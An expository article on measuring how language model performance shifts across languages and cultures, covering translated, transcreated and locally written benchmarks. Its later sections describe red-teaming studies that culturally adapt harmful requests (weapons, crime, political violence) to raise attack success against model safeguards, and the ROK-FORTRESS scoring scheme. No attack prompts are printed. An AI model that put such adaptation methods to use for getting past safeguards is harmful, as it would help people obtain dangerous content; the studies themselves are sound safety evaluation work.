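# Measuring how AI performance changes across languages and cultures

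## What changes when a system is used in another language or culture

Cross-cultural evaluation of AI measures how well a system works for people who differ in language, customs and institutions. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers test these models mainly in English, yet people use them in many other languages. A model that passes a medical examination in English may do worse on the same questions in Zulu. A model may also write fluent Hindi but give advice that suits a household in Ohio rather than one in India.

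Researchers usually measure performance with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. When the answers are free text, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Scores tend to be lowest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training and testing.

*HealMed* (2026) is a medical benchmark with 1,000 questions in each of nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation. On the questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the average accuracy of 14 models was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. In Thai, which the paper also counts as lower-resource, accuracy was 5.9 points lower than in English, a slightly smaller drop than in Chinese. The gap between higher- and lower-resource languages also varied widely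 by model. It was 1.9 to 5.5 points for the five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, and 13.6 to 20.8 points for three models with special medical training.

The recurring questions in this subject are how researchers measure performance in each place, whether one number can summarize the result, how local norms that change the right answer affect comparisons, and when a system's failure to work well across cultures is a safety issue.

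### Error at a site

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a system and the data it meets in use. Here the difference lies between sites. A site is a place or community where people test or use the system, with its own language, norms and institutions. Write f for the system, x for an input such as a question, and y for the right answer. The error of the system at site s is its expected loss over that site's questions and right answers:

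R_s(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P_s

P_s describes which questions people at site s ask, how often they ask them, and which answers are correct there. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, R_s is the error rate. The change from site A to site B is R_B minus R_A.

A system's measured performance can change in another language because a translation error changed the question. If a doctor prescribes 10 milligrams of a medicine per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 20 kilograms, the correct dose is 200 milligrams in any country, but translating the question can introduce an error. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) records a Romanian version of an arithmetic problem in which pounds became kilograms, which invalidated the original calculation. If the same error changed a child's weight from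 44 pounds (about 20 kilograms) to 44 kilograms, the computed dose would rise from 200 to 440 milligrams.

In the other question, a user has just been offered a gift and asks whether to accept it at once. Scroope and Evason write in *Chinese Culture*, an online etiquette guide, that a Chinese recipient may decline two or three times out of politeness before accepting. A user who followed that custom where people take a refusal at face value would lose the gift. *NormAd* (2024) tested earlier models, up to GPT-4, on four areas of etiquette and found them consistently weak on gifts, where norms can extend to number, colour and presentation.

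In the notation of *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of educational software, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X), and either factor can change. Input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, is a change in P(X), the questions people ask, while the right answer to any given question stays the same. The dose problem can change only in this way, through how people ask it. Answer shift, which statisticians call concept shift, is a change in P(Y|X), the right answer to the same question, as can happen with the gift problem. In practice, moving a system from one site to another usually involves both kinds of shift.

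To divide a change in error between them, let r_s(x) be the system's average loss on question x when site s supplies the right answer, and let E_s be an average over the questions people ask at s. Then, as in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025):

R_B − R_A = (E_B[r_A(x)] − E_A[r_A(x)]) + E_B[r_B(x) − r_A(x)]

The bracketed difference is the effect of the input shift, in which the questions change but the answers are still those of A. The last term is the effect of the answer shift.

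Suppose that both sites use English, and that at A 90% of questions are about doses and 10% are about gifts. The system gets 5% of the dose questions and 10% of the gift questions wrong, so R_A is 5.5%. At B, 60% of questions are about doses and 40% are about gifts. The error rate on dose questions is still 5%, but the system gives the same advice about gifts as at A, and that advice is wrong 70% of the time at B, so R_B is 31%. By the formula, 1.5 points of the 25.5-point rise come from the new mix of questions and 24 come from the change in which answers are correct.

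Those shares depend on the order of the steps. If the answers change first, while the mix of questions stays as it is at A, the answer shift accounts for only 6 points and the input shift for 19.5. Instead of using either site's mix, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure the effect of changed answers on a shared set of inputs, weighted towards those common at both sites. Their preferred weighting would give the answer shift about 11 points here. They acknowledge that other weightings are possible, so how much of the gap counts as cultural depends on which questions are used for the comparison.

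Cai and colleagues point out that one can compare losses on the same input only where that input occurs at both sites, and a question typed in Zulu does not occur where everybody types English. Their method allows inputs to be grouped by a shared feature instead. For a translated benchmark the obvious feature is meaning, so the English and Zulu versions of the dose problem form a pair. Both the wording and the right answer can differ within a pair. On the dose problem only the wording differs, so a lower score in Zulu reflects an input shift, provided the translation is sound. On the gift problem a lower score could come from the different wording or from a different right answer.

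Answer shift often happens because the question leaves something out. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes such shifts in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders, and an unstated country is a missing variable in this sense. The answer to "Should I accept the gift at once?" depends on the place, while "Should I accept the gift at once in China?" has roughly one answer wherever the user types it. Adding the country therefore turns much of an answer shift into an input shift. For statistical models, Cai and colleagues similarly recommend searching for extra variables that make the relation between input and answer stable. People rarely tell a chatbot which country they live in, because it seems too obvious to mention.

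### Keeping an answer and adapting it

Cultural robustness means acceptable performance across sites. It requires a system to keep answers that should stay the same, such as a dose, and change those that should differ, such as advice about a gift. Consistency across cultures and adaptation to each culture are different goals, and a simple score can reward one at the expense of the other.

Take a benchmark made up of only these two questions, and three systems that all answer both correctly at site A.

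| What the system does at site B | Answers that match those at A | Right answers at B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats both answers | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Keeps the dose, changes the gift advice to fit B | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Changes the dose, changes the gift advice to fit B | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

A score for agreement between sites ranks highest the system that gives the same answers everywhere, while a score against each site's own right answers favors the system that keeps the dose the same and adapts its advice about gifts. Anyone who publishes a "cross-cultural" score therefore has to state which of these it rewards. The second score is better, but it counts a wrong dose and awkward gift advice as equal errors.

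Agreement between languages is also separate from accuracy. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 60% in each of two languages but fails on entirely different questions, so its accuracy is stable while its consistency is low. A model can be perfectly consistent with no accuracy if it invents the same false answers in both languages.

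In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) scored universal knowledge, such as the percentage of the body that is water, separately from knowledge that should vary by culture, such as the emergency telephone number. They tested four methods for making a model treat different languages more alike, all on Google's Gemma 12B. Averaged over six languages, every method raised the universal score and lowered the cultural one, so a test of universal knowledge alone would have missed the loss. The method with the largest cultural loss gained 1.9 points on universal knowledge and lost 3.4 on cultural knowledge.

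Even in medicine, it is hard to separate questions whose answers should be the same everywhere from questions whose answers may vary. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a drug's mechanism of action, which is the same everywhere, with screening guidelines, which legitimately vary between countries. For example, doctors in the United States and in German-speaking countries use different tools to find osteoporosis patients at high risk of fracture. The American tool uses about ten variables, while the German-language one uses bone density, age, gender and around fifty others. Yet most builders of multilingual medical benchmarks translate the questions and keep the original answers. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates the two kinds of question.

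They also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States which principle they preferred. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% of the Germans chose consistency, while 57% of the Americans chose adaptation. Respondents had to pick one principle for medical questions in general, so some of the disagreement may come from people having different questions in mind. For example, a pharmacist thinking of doses and a nurse thinking of diet could choose different principles even if they would agree on each specific case.

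The form of an answer may also need to change even when its content doesn't. The dose is still 200 milligrams in Korean, but a Korean reader expects the answer to use the right level of politeness. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Korean user who felt "a bit offended" when ChatGPT suddenly switched to informal speech. A test that checks only the number would miss this kind of error.

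### Language, culture and nationality

Culture has no agreed definition. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition that covers what people make, how they behave, and what they know and value. Language is part of culture, but fluency in a language does not guarantee competence in the rest. Dev and colleagues warn that users may overestimate a model's competence when it converses easily in a local language.

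Test designers often use language as a stand-in for culture, because every question is written in some language but few name a country. Han and colleagues deleted phrases such as "in Greece" from their cultural questions, so that only the language indicated the place. For questions in Spanish, they counted Spain's answers as correct. A model that answered with a Mexican custom could therefore lose marks, even if its answer would suit most people in Mexico.

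Many cultures can share one language. As Bui and colleagues note, a medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, whose clinical norms and available resources differ. English varies too. The word "chips" refers to different foods in Britain and the United States, and Oh and colleagues cite research in which annotators from five English-speaking countries disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech. A country can also have many languages; India has 22 official ones.

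Models also respond separately to the user's language and to the user's country. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), naming the user's country had a large effect on the values in the answers of all three models tested. Switching to the user's native language as well moved Claude further towards collectivist advice, while Gemini appeared to move the other way. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) treats language and culture as closely associated in its tests, but acknowledges that language is a noisy proxy for culture.

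Nationality is the right label for things a state sets, such as emergency numbers and drug licences, but a poor one for customs. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people from five regions of India 611 questions about everyday life, with five participants in each region. They counted a region as having an answer when at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, but the answer was the same across regions for only 52 of those (39.4%). For example, when asked for the most common gift to new parents, participants from the north said jewellery, those from the south said bangles, and those from the east and west said clothes.

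Twenty-five people are too few to represent India, and the rule for agreement was strict, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. A looser rule would raise the 39.4% figure. Regions may also be too large a unit, since participants in the east agreed among themselves on only 276 of the 515 questions that produced an answer in any region. The right size for a site therefore depends on the question. The whole country is enough for a question about a law, but a question about weddings may need a single district.

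When asked about a country's customs, a model may also favor those of certain regions. Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight models multiple-choice questions about India without naming a region. Each option was the answer from one or more regions. The models picked Central and North Indian answers 30 to 40% more often than they would have if choosing evenly. Someone in Kolkata who asks what is customary in India may therefore be told what is customary in Delhi.

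## How test questions are carried from one language to another

Most multilingual tests begin as English ones. Their developers can translate the English questions, rewrite them to suit another society, or ask local people to write new ones. Transcreation means rewriting a question so that its people, institutions and situation belong to the target culture while its purpose stays the same.

| Method | Starting material | Who does the work | What stays the same | Typical errors |
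|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | An existing test, usually in English | Translators, software or a language model, sometimes with native speakers checking | The question, its setting and its answer | Unnatural phrasing, lost meaning, foreign names and institutions |
| Transcreation | An existing test, plus facts about the target society | Usually a language model, with human reviewers | The purpose of the question and, in mathematics, the numbers | Implausible details, unintended changes in difficulty |
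| Local authorship | Local exams, news or encyclopedia articles | Native speakers | The format and the instructions to writers | Uneven difficulty, questions with no counterpart in other languages |

### Translation

A translated test lets researchers compare languages question by question. If a model answers a question correctly in English but not in Tamil, the subject matter can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both. For this reason, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,880 English questions with 23,746 versions in 13 other languages.

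The comparison fails if the translation changes the question, as when pounds became kilograms in the Romanian arithmetic problem. Du and colleagues removed 237 exam questions whose versions did not match across languages. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares questions about local cultures with their English translations. Native speakers graded each translation from 1 (important meaning lost) to 3 (faithful), and the researchers kept only the questions that scored 3. This protects the comparison, but it may change what the test covers. A term with no English equivalent is hard to translate faithfully, so questions about the most distinctive customs are the most likely to be removed.

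Even an accurate translation tends to follow the wording of the original. Linguists use the term translationese for the result, which is correct but not what a native speaker would have written. To see how much this matters, Du and colleagues gave 25 models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. The questions came from two tests: Belebele, which measures reading comprehension, and XNLI, which measures how well a model can tell whether one sentence follows from another.

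| Average accuracy | English | Translated by a language model | Translated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

The models did better on the machine translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, although the difference was statistically significant in only 12. The gap between Tamil and English on Belebele was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the machine translation. Du and colleagues think that language models stay closer to the English when they translate, which makes the text easier for other language models. The scores alone cannot rule out mistakes by the human translators, which would produce the same pattern.

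Older translation software seems to have had the opposite effect, lowering scores. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared human translations with Google Translate's. All 11 models tested scored lower on average with Google's translations, by 0.4 to 5.8 points, and the researchers suspect that some of those translations made questions unanswerable. The effect also depends on the language. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally did better on human translations in French, but that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on machine translations in Yoruba. The researchers attribute the Yoruba result to models learning the language largely from machine-translated text. A score gap between two languages is therefore hard to interpret unless the test's makers say who or what translated the questions.

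### Foreign content in a translated test

Even a perfect translation keeps the subject matter of the original. MMLU is an English exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and developers often use translated versions of it to test models in other languages. Singh and colleagues checked how much of MMLU depends on knowing a particular culture.

The sample had 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all. At least three people read each question in English and tagged it if a correct answer required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them chose the same tag, and as neutral otherwise. In total, 792 questions, or 28%, were sensitive. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the cultural tags, and North America for 64.5% of the regional tags. One sensitive question requires identifying the false statement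 about voting behavior in the United States. Another is about the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, an American phrase for a small family firm.

A question is "sensitive" here because of what a reader has to know to answer it, whether or not the right answer changes between places. The question about American voters has the same answer in Delhi as in Ohio. Asking it in Hindi tests whether a model can use its knowledge of the United States in Hindi, and a perfect score on such questions would not show that the model knows anything about India.

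Singh and colleagues then built Global-MMLU, which has the whole exam in 42 languages including English. They translated every question with Google Translate rather than a language model, partly because language models tend to favor text they generated themselves. Paid professionals revised part of the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and volunteers revised some questions in 11 more languages. The researchers used professional translations published by OpenAI for another ten languages, and the remaining 16 have only machine translations. Each translated question keeps the labels given to the English original.

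To see whether the sensitive questions affect which model looks best, the researchers ranked 14 models from 2024 in each language on the full sample of 2,850 questions, then on the sensitive questions alone and on the neutral questions alone. Compared with the full-sample ranking, the 14 models together moved an average of 7.3 positions per language on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the neutral ones, or about half a place and a quarter of a place per model. Chinese had the most movement, with a total of 16 positions on the sensitive questions, including a three-place drop for the small model Qwen2.5 7B. In Italian, Japanese and Portuguese, the ranking on the neutral questions was the same as on the full sample.

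Some of this difference has nothing to do with culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to stay close to the original. The two sets also cover different subjects. Humanities account for 56% of the sensitive questions but 10% of the neutral ones, while science and mathematics account for 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is good at history and bad at algebra would rank higher on the sensitive set even if every question were about the country where it was developed.

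A smaller version, Global-MMLU Lite, largely removes both problems. It has 200 sensitive and 200 neutral questions in 15 languages, drawn from the same subjects. Singh and colleagues ranked seven models on it, and the rank changes in their table add up to 40 positions on the sensitive questions and 56 on the neutral ones. So with the sets balanced, the sensitive questions did not reorder the models more than the neutral ones, but they did produce lower scores that varied more between languages. In the full version, the sensitive questions had looked easier because the neutral set contained most of the mathematics and medicine.

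There is only weak evidence that culture changes which model ranks first. There is better evidence that the test content itself depends on culture, since more than a quarter of a widely used "multilingual" exam requires cultural or regional knowledge, most of it about the West.

### Transcreation

The simplest kind of transcreation changes only the surface details of a question. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems full of American names, dollars and baseball tickets. One language model replaced those details with blanks, and another filled the blanks with details from India, China, Japan, Korea or Africa. The problems stayed in English and kept the same numbers, so the correct answers did not change. Any change in accuracy would be an effect of input shift.

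Six open models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, mostly did worse on the new versions. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest average drop, 13 points on the African problems, and lost 8.7 points on the Japanese ones. Gemma 3 27B hardly changed, and gained 1.3 points on the Chinese version.

In one problem, Jim watches television for two hours and then reads for half as long, three times a week. The question is how many hours this takes in four weeks. Mixtral 8x7B correctly answered 36. When the name Jim was replaced with Li, Sujin or Ken, it answered 12, leaving out the fact that he does this three times a week.

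The study shows that performance on these problems depends on details that should not matter, but not how much of the drop is cultural. The drop doesn't establish that the model reasons worse about people with Asian names, because language models sometimes change their answers after any rewording, and Tomar and colleagues did not include a version that swapped Jim for another American name. GSM8K has also been public since 2021, and a model that saw the original problems in training would lose some of that advantage on any altered copy, whatever culture the new details came from.

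The adapted problems also had weaknesses. If the currency changes but the numbers do not, a three-dollar snack can become an implausible three-yen snack. The African version combined Kenya, Tanzania, Morocco and Nigeria. Three computer science students of Indian origin checked all the versions, so nobody from Japan, Korea or any African country confirmed that the local details sounded right.

Transcreation can also change the situation a test question describes. Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) did this in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* for safety tests, which check whether a model refuses harmful requests. They started with 500 English requests for each of four languages: Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. They translated each request directly and also made an adapted version. For the adapted version, a language model reduced the request to its intent and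 left blanks for specifics such as the place or the people involved. It then filled the blanks with material that experts had collected from local news, laws and online communities. Experts checked whether the results sounded natural and kept the original intent.

GPT-4.1 graded every request for cultural depth, from 0 (no local context) to 3 (detailed context). The researchers also measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer from a model. The rates below are averages over four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

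| Language | Depth, translated | Depth, adapted | Attack success, translated | Attack success, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.04 | 1.74 | 29.1% | 38.2% |
| Japanese | 0.42 | 1.89 | 25.9% | 33.8% |
| Thai | 0.07 | 1.40 | 36.0% | 47.8% |
| Khmer | 0.15 | 2.51 | 51.6% | 60.1% |

The translated requests averaged 0.17 for depth. A low score was almost inevitable, because an English scenario has no Korean content to preserve and the grading rewards the kind of material that adaptation adds. The attack success rates are more informative. They were higher for the adapted requests in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 points on average. A developer who tested these models only with translated requests would have overestimated their safety.

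Local context may not be the only reason. The adapted requests were also more plausible (the Japanese ones rose from 2.84 to 4.37 out of 5), and a realistic request might be more effective in any culture. Adaptation also did not raise the rate for every type of harm. For false or misleading information in Korean, the rate was 15.5 points lower with the adapted requests.

### Questions written by local authors

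Translation and transcreation both start from questions written for English tests. Local authors can write questions about things that no English test mentions. MultiLoKo uses locally written questions in 31 languages, with 500 questions in each.

Hupkes and Bogoychev took paragraphs from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (local, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (global, such as YouTube), and the researchers dropped everything above 3. Native speakers then wrote questions with one short correct answer. A separate group reviewed the questions, and two more people tried to answer each one. A question was dropped if either of them thought the official answer was wrong, or gave a different one because the question was ambiguous.

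Translators put the 500 English questions into the other 30 languages. Each of those languages therefore has two tests of the same length and format, one about local topics and one about topics familiar to English speakers. The best of the 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered only 34.4% of the local questions correctly on average.

For some languages, the choice of test changed a model's score by more than 20 points. The difference between GPT-4o's scores on the two tests ranged from 22 points in one direction to 14 in the other, but averaged less than half a point across all the languages. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the tests were interchangeable, but one deciding which languages to improve could pick the wrong ones. The 11 models ranked in the same order on both tests.

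When each language's questions are written locally, scores can't be compared question by question, so a language can look easy because its writers wrote easy questions. Tagalog had the second-highest average score in MultiLoKo, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were less complex. As a partial check, they had the local questions translated into English, where questions that are hard in themselves should stay hard. Bengali's questions went from 26th easiest to 4th, which suggests that the models had scored poorly because their Bengali was weak, not because the questions were hard.

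In most languages, by contrast, models did better when a question was in the language of the place it was about. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher on average in the local language than in English. *CulturALL* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about practical situations in 14 languages. Accuracy was 36.40% with English translations, 8.08% lower than with the originals. *CulturALL* suggests that translation may have removed some of the cultural context. Another possible explanation is that the models learned the relevant facts in the local language and have trouble retrieving them in English. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment that varies language and culture separately.

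*MSQA* (2026) also uses local sources for its 1,064 questions, which cover 11 language groups. Each question must have a single answer that anyone can verify. This makes grading easy but favors facts over customs. The test can include a question about the name of a Swedish singer, but usually not one about whether to accept a gift.

### Whether a translated test can stand in for a local one

Local tests are expensive, so it would help to know when a translated test gives the same result. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ran 29 models on translated MMLU and on seven local tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when both tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

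Agreement was highest, at 0.89, for a collection of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, where the translated and local tests ranked about 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order. Agreement was lowest, at 0.51, for a test of facts about Swedish people and events, where they agreed on about three in four pairs. That test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so the format may explain part of the difference.

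High agreement can be misleading, because large models tend to beat small ones at everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score helps to predict the local score once two other things are known:

local score = a + b × log(model size) + c × reading score + d × translated MMLU score

The reading score comes from Belebele in the same language. If d is reliably above zero, the translated exam adds information beyond model size and reading ability. It clearly added information for four of the seven local tests, including the entrance and licensing exams, but its contribution was not significant for the Swedish facts.

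The Danish citizenship test shows why the extra step matters. About 95% of its questions need local knowledge, yet its ranking of models agreed well with that of translated MMLU, at 0.82. However, the translated score explained less than 1% of additional variation in the Danish results. Most of the agreement came from generally strong models doing well on both tests. The same may be true of MultiLoKo, whose ranking did not change between local and translated questions. A translated exam is often good enough for choosing the better of two very different models, but it is a poor guide to how much a model knows about Denmark.

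### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. MMLU has been on the internet since 2020, and contamination can affect its translations too, since a model that memorized an answer in English may be able to give it in Swahili. If the memory carries over completely, both scores are too high and the gap between them is unaffected. If it carries over only in part, the English score is inflated more and the gap looks wider than it is.

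None of these studies measures how large the effect is. But when Thellmann and colleagues added each model's English MMLU score to their equation, the translated score still helped predict scores on six of the seven local tests. A translated exam therefore measures more than familiarity with MMLU's content, though some of each score could still come from memory.

New local questions avoid contamination only until someone publishes them. Hupkes and Bogoychev released half of MultiLoKo and kept the other half private, with scores available only through an outside provider. The models averaged 24% on the public half and 21% on the private half, but the private half deliberately covers less visited Wikipedia pages, so the gap is not a sign of contamination. Local exams can end up in training data too. Hupkes and Bogoychev know of only one prominent model release that used EXAMS, a collection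 of school exams in 16 languages, and its developers used it for training.

### Which languages the tests cover

People speak more than 7,000 languages. Global-MMLU covers 42 of them, MultiLoKo covers 31, the tests by Du and colleagues cover 14, and the safety requests by Choi and colleagues cover four. Belebele is unusually broad, with 122 language varieties, but it measures only reading comprehension.

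Which languages a test includes often depends on what is available. Volunteers could add a language to Global-MMLU's reviewed set once they had worked through at least 50 questions, so a language needed willing speakers. MultiLoKo's method requires thousands of well-read Wikipedia pages, and Thellmann and colleagues needed existing local tests. These conditions favor languages with plenty of digital text. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have comparatively few. Models also tend to perform best in languages with plenty of digital text, so their average score over the tested languages is probably higher than it would be over all languages.

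Choi and colleagues explain why they chose their languages, which is unusual. They wanted two from East Asia and two from Southeast Asia, including Khmer, which has about 17 million speakers and very little digital text. They also preferred countries where most people belong to one ethnic group, because this makes it easier to write requests that suit the whole country. As a result, their method is still untested in a country like India, where even the usual gift to new parents differs by region.

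### The current gap to English

Du and colleagues provide figures from November 2026 for 25 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with 26 to 57 billion parameters. Each is a version of Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, or a combination of the two, that developers trained further to choose among fixed options, such as whether a message is harmful. The models' accuracy in English was between 87% and 91%.

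All 25 models did worse in each of the 13 other languages, by an average of 3.5 points. The loss was 1.6 to 2.6 points in eight languages, including Malay, German and Chinese, 4.1 to 5.0 in Arabic, Hindi and Thai, 7.3 in Swahili, and 7.8 in Tamil. These figures probably understate the gap, since a language model translated about a fifth of the questions. On human translations alone, the average loss was 4.1 points, and the loss in Swahili was 8.8.

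The loss also depended on the task. Models could identify the topic of a text about as well in other languages as in English, but they lost 9.8 points when judging whether one sentence follows from another and 8.3 on MMLU. Their confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. This matters when software accepts only answers above a certain confidence, because a cutoff that let through 5% wrong answers in English let through 10% in Tamil.

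Commercial models may have a smaller gap, as they did on HealMed's medical questions. HealMed and the study by Du and colleagues both compared languages using the same questions in each, so their figures do not measure any lack of local knowledge.

An average also hides large differences between models that score similarly in English. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points on average, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. One developer's Qwen3.8-based model lost 15.0 points in Tamil, while its Gemma 4-based model lost 3.0. In German, Spanish and Malay, however, no family of models lost more than 2.2 points on average.

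## Separating the effect of language from the effect of culture

Someone in Seoul usually asks a chatbot questions in Korean about a Korean bank, law or city, so both the language and the setting differ from those of an American test in English. Comparing scores on that test with scores on a local Korean test can't show whether the language or the setting caused the difference. Translating the American test into Korean changes only the language, but it keeps American institutions that few people in Seoul ask about. A lower score on the translated test could come from the Korean wording itself or from the unusual combination of Korean wording and an American setting.

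A crossed design tests every combination:

| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English wording | Original question | English question about Korean institutions |
| Korean wording | Translated question | Korean question about Korean institutions |

If the translation is sound, cells in the same column differ only in language, and cells in the same row differ only in setting. If Korean wording has a different effect in the two columns, language and setting interact.

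Many earlier studies cover only part of this table. Tomar and colleagues covered the top row by keeping their mathematics problems in English and changing the setting. Choi and colleagues compared translated and adapted requests in the same language, which covers the bottom row. MultiLoKo has all four combinations because translators worked in both directions, but its Swedish questions are not versions of its English ones, so a gap between the columns could arise simply because one set of questions was harder.

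### The design of ROK-FORTRESS

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) fills all four cells with versions of the same safety tests. The team comes from the Korea AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, an American company that supplies AI training data and evaluations. Each of the benchmark's 1,235 tasks contains a harmful request written to get past a model's safeguards. The tasks cover weapons such as explosives and chemical agents (389), crime (382), political violence (370), and leaks of military or infrastructure information (94).

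Of these tasks, 565 mention no particular place and exist in two versions, English and Korean. The other 670 are culture-specific and exist in all four versions. Native Korean speakers replaced the American agencies, places and people with Korean ones of similar role and scale, while keeping the intent of the request. Each task also has a harmless request on the same topic, so that a model that refuses everything does not look perfect.

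The researchers score answers to the harmful requests with a list of one to seven yes-or-no criteria, each describing a kind of harmful content. Three LLM judges vote on each criterion. The criteria have weights of 1 for generic information, 2 for practical help and 3 for the most dangerous content. For a single task:

risk = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria), or 0 if the model safely refuses

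If a task has criteria with weights 3, 3, 2 and 2, and an answer meets one of weight 3 and one of weight 2, its risk is 5/10, or 0.5. The tier-weighted risk score (TRS) is the average risk over all tasks, multiplied by 100. A lower score means less harmful content, whether from caution or from answers too vague to help anyone.

Two formulas then summarize the changes:

linguistic drop = TRS(English) − TRS(Korean)

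contextual drop = ½ × [TRS(English, US) − TRS(English, Korea) + TRS(Korean, US) − TRS(Korean, Korea)]

The linguistic drop uses the 565 tasks that mention no place. The contextual drop uses the 670 culture-specific tasks and averages the effect of the setting over both languages. (One passage of the paper describes it as measured in English only, which would be the first half of the formula.)

Suppose that a model scores 38 in English and 27 in Korean on the tasks that mention no place. Its linguistic drop is 11 points. On the culture-specific tasks, suppose it gets these scores, which are also invented:

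| Invented TRS | American setting | Korean setting | Drop from the Korean setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| English wording | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Korean wording | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| Drop from the Korean wording | 12 | 8 | |

The contextual drop is the average of 6 and 2, or 4 points. The interaction is the difference between the two language drops, 12 − 8, also 4 points. If the effects of language and setting added up, the fully Korean version would score 40 − 12 − 6 = 22, but it scores 26. A developer with only a translated test would see the 12-point drop and wrongly expect the same drop for requests about Korea.

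The size of an interaction depends partly on the scale. If Korean wording cut every score by 30%, it would take 12 points off a score of 40 but 10.2 off a score of 34. That is an interaction of 1.8 points, although the proportional effect is the same in both settings.

### Lower risk scores in Korean

Lee and colleagues tested 14 models, four of them Korean, and found that risk scores generally fell in Korean settings. They had expected models to be less safe there, because developers train safeguards largely on Western examples. On the tasks that mention no place, 12 of the 14 models had lower risk scores in Korean, and the average drop was 10.2 points. The drop ranged from 7.9 points for weapons to 12.9 for leaks across the four subject areas.

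The average contextual drop was 4.5 points. The Korean setting lowered every model's score when the wording was English, and lowered the scores of 11 of the 14 models when it was Korean. The paper describes the effect of language as about 2.5 times that of setting, but the two averages come from different tasks, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

The table below gives results for each model. The two drops leave out refusals, so they measure how harmful the answers were when a model answered, while the interaction includes refusals. A positive interaction means Korean wording lowered the score less in the Korean setting than in the American one.

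| Model | Linguistic drop | Contextual drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korean) | 19.0 | 5.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.4 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| K-EXAONE (Korean) | 14.8 | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Kanana 2 (Korean) | 8.0 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
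| Kimi K2 | 7.3 | 3.3 | −3.4 |
| Solar Open (Korean) | 4.4 | 2.7 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.3 | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| o4-mini | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3.0 | 6.4 | 3.0 |

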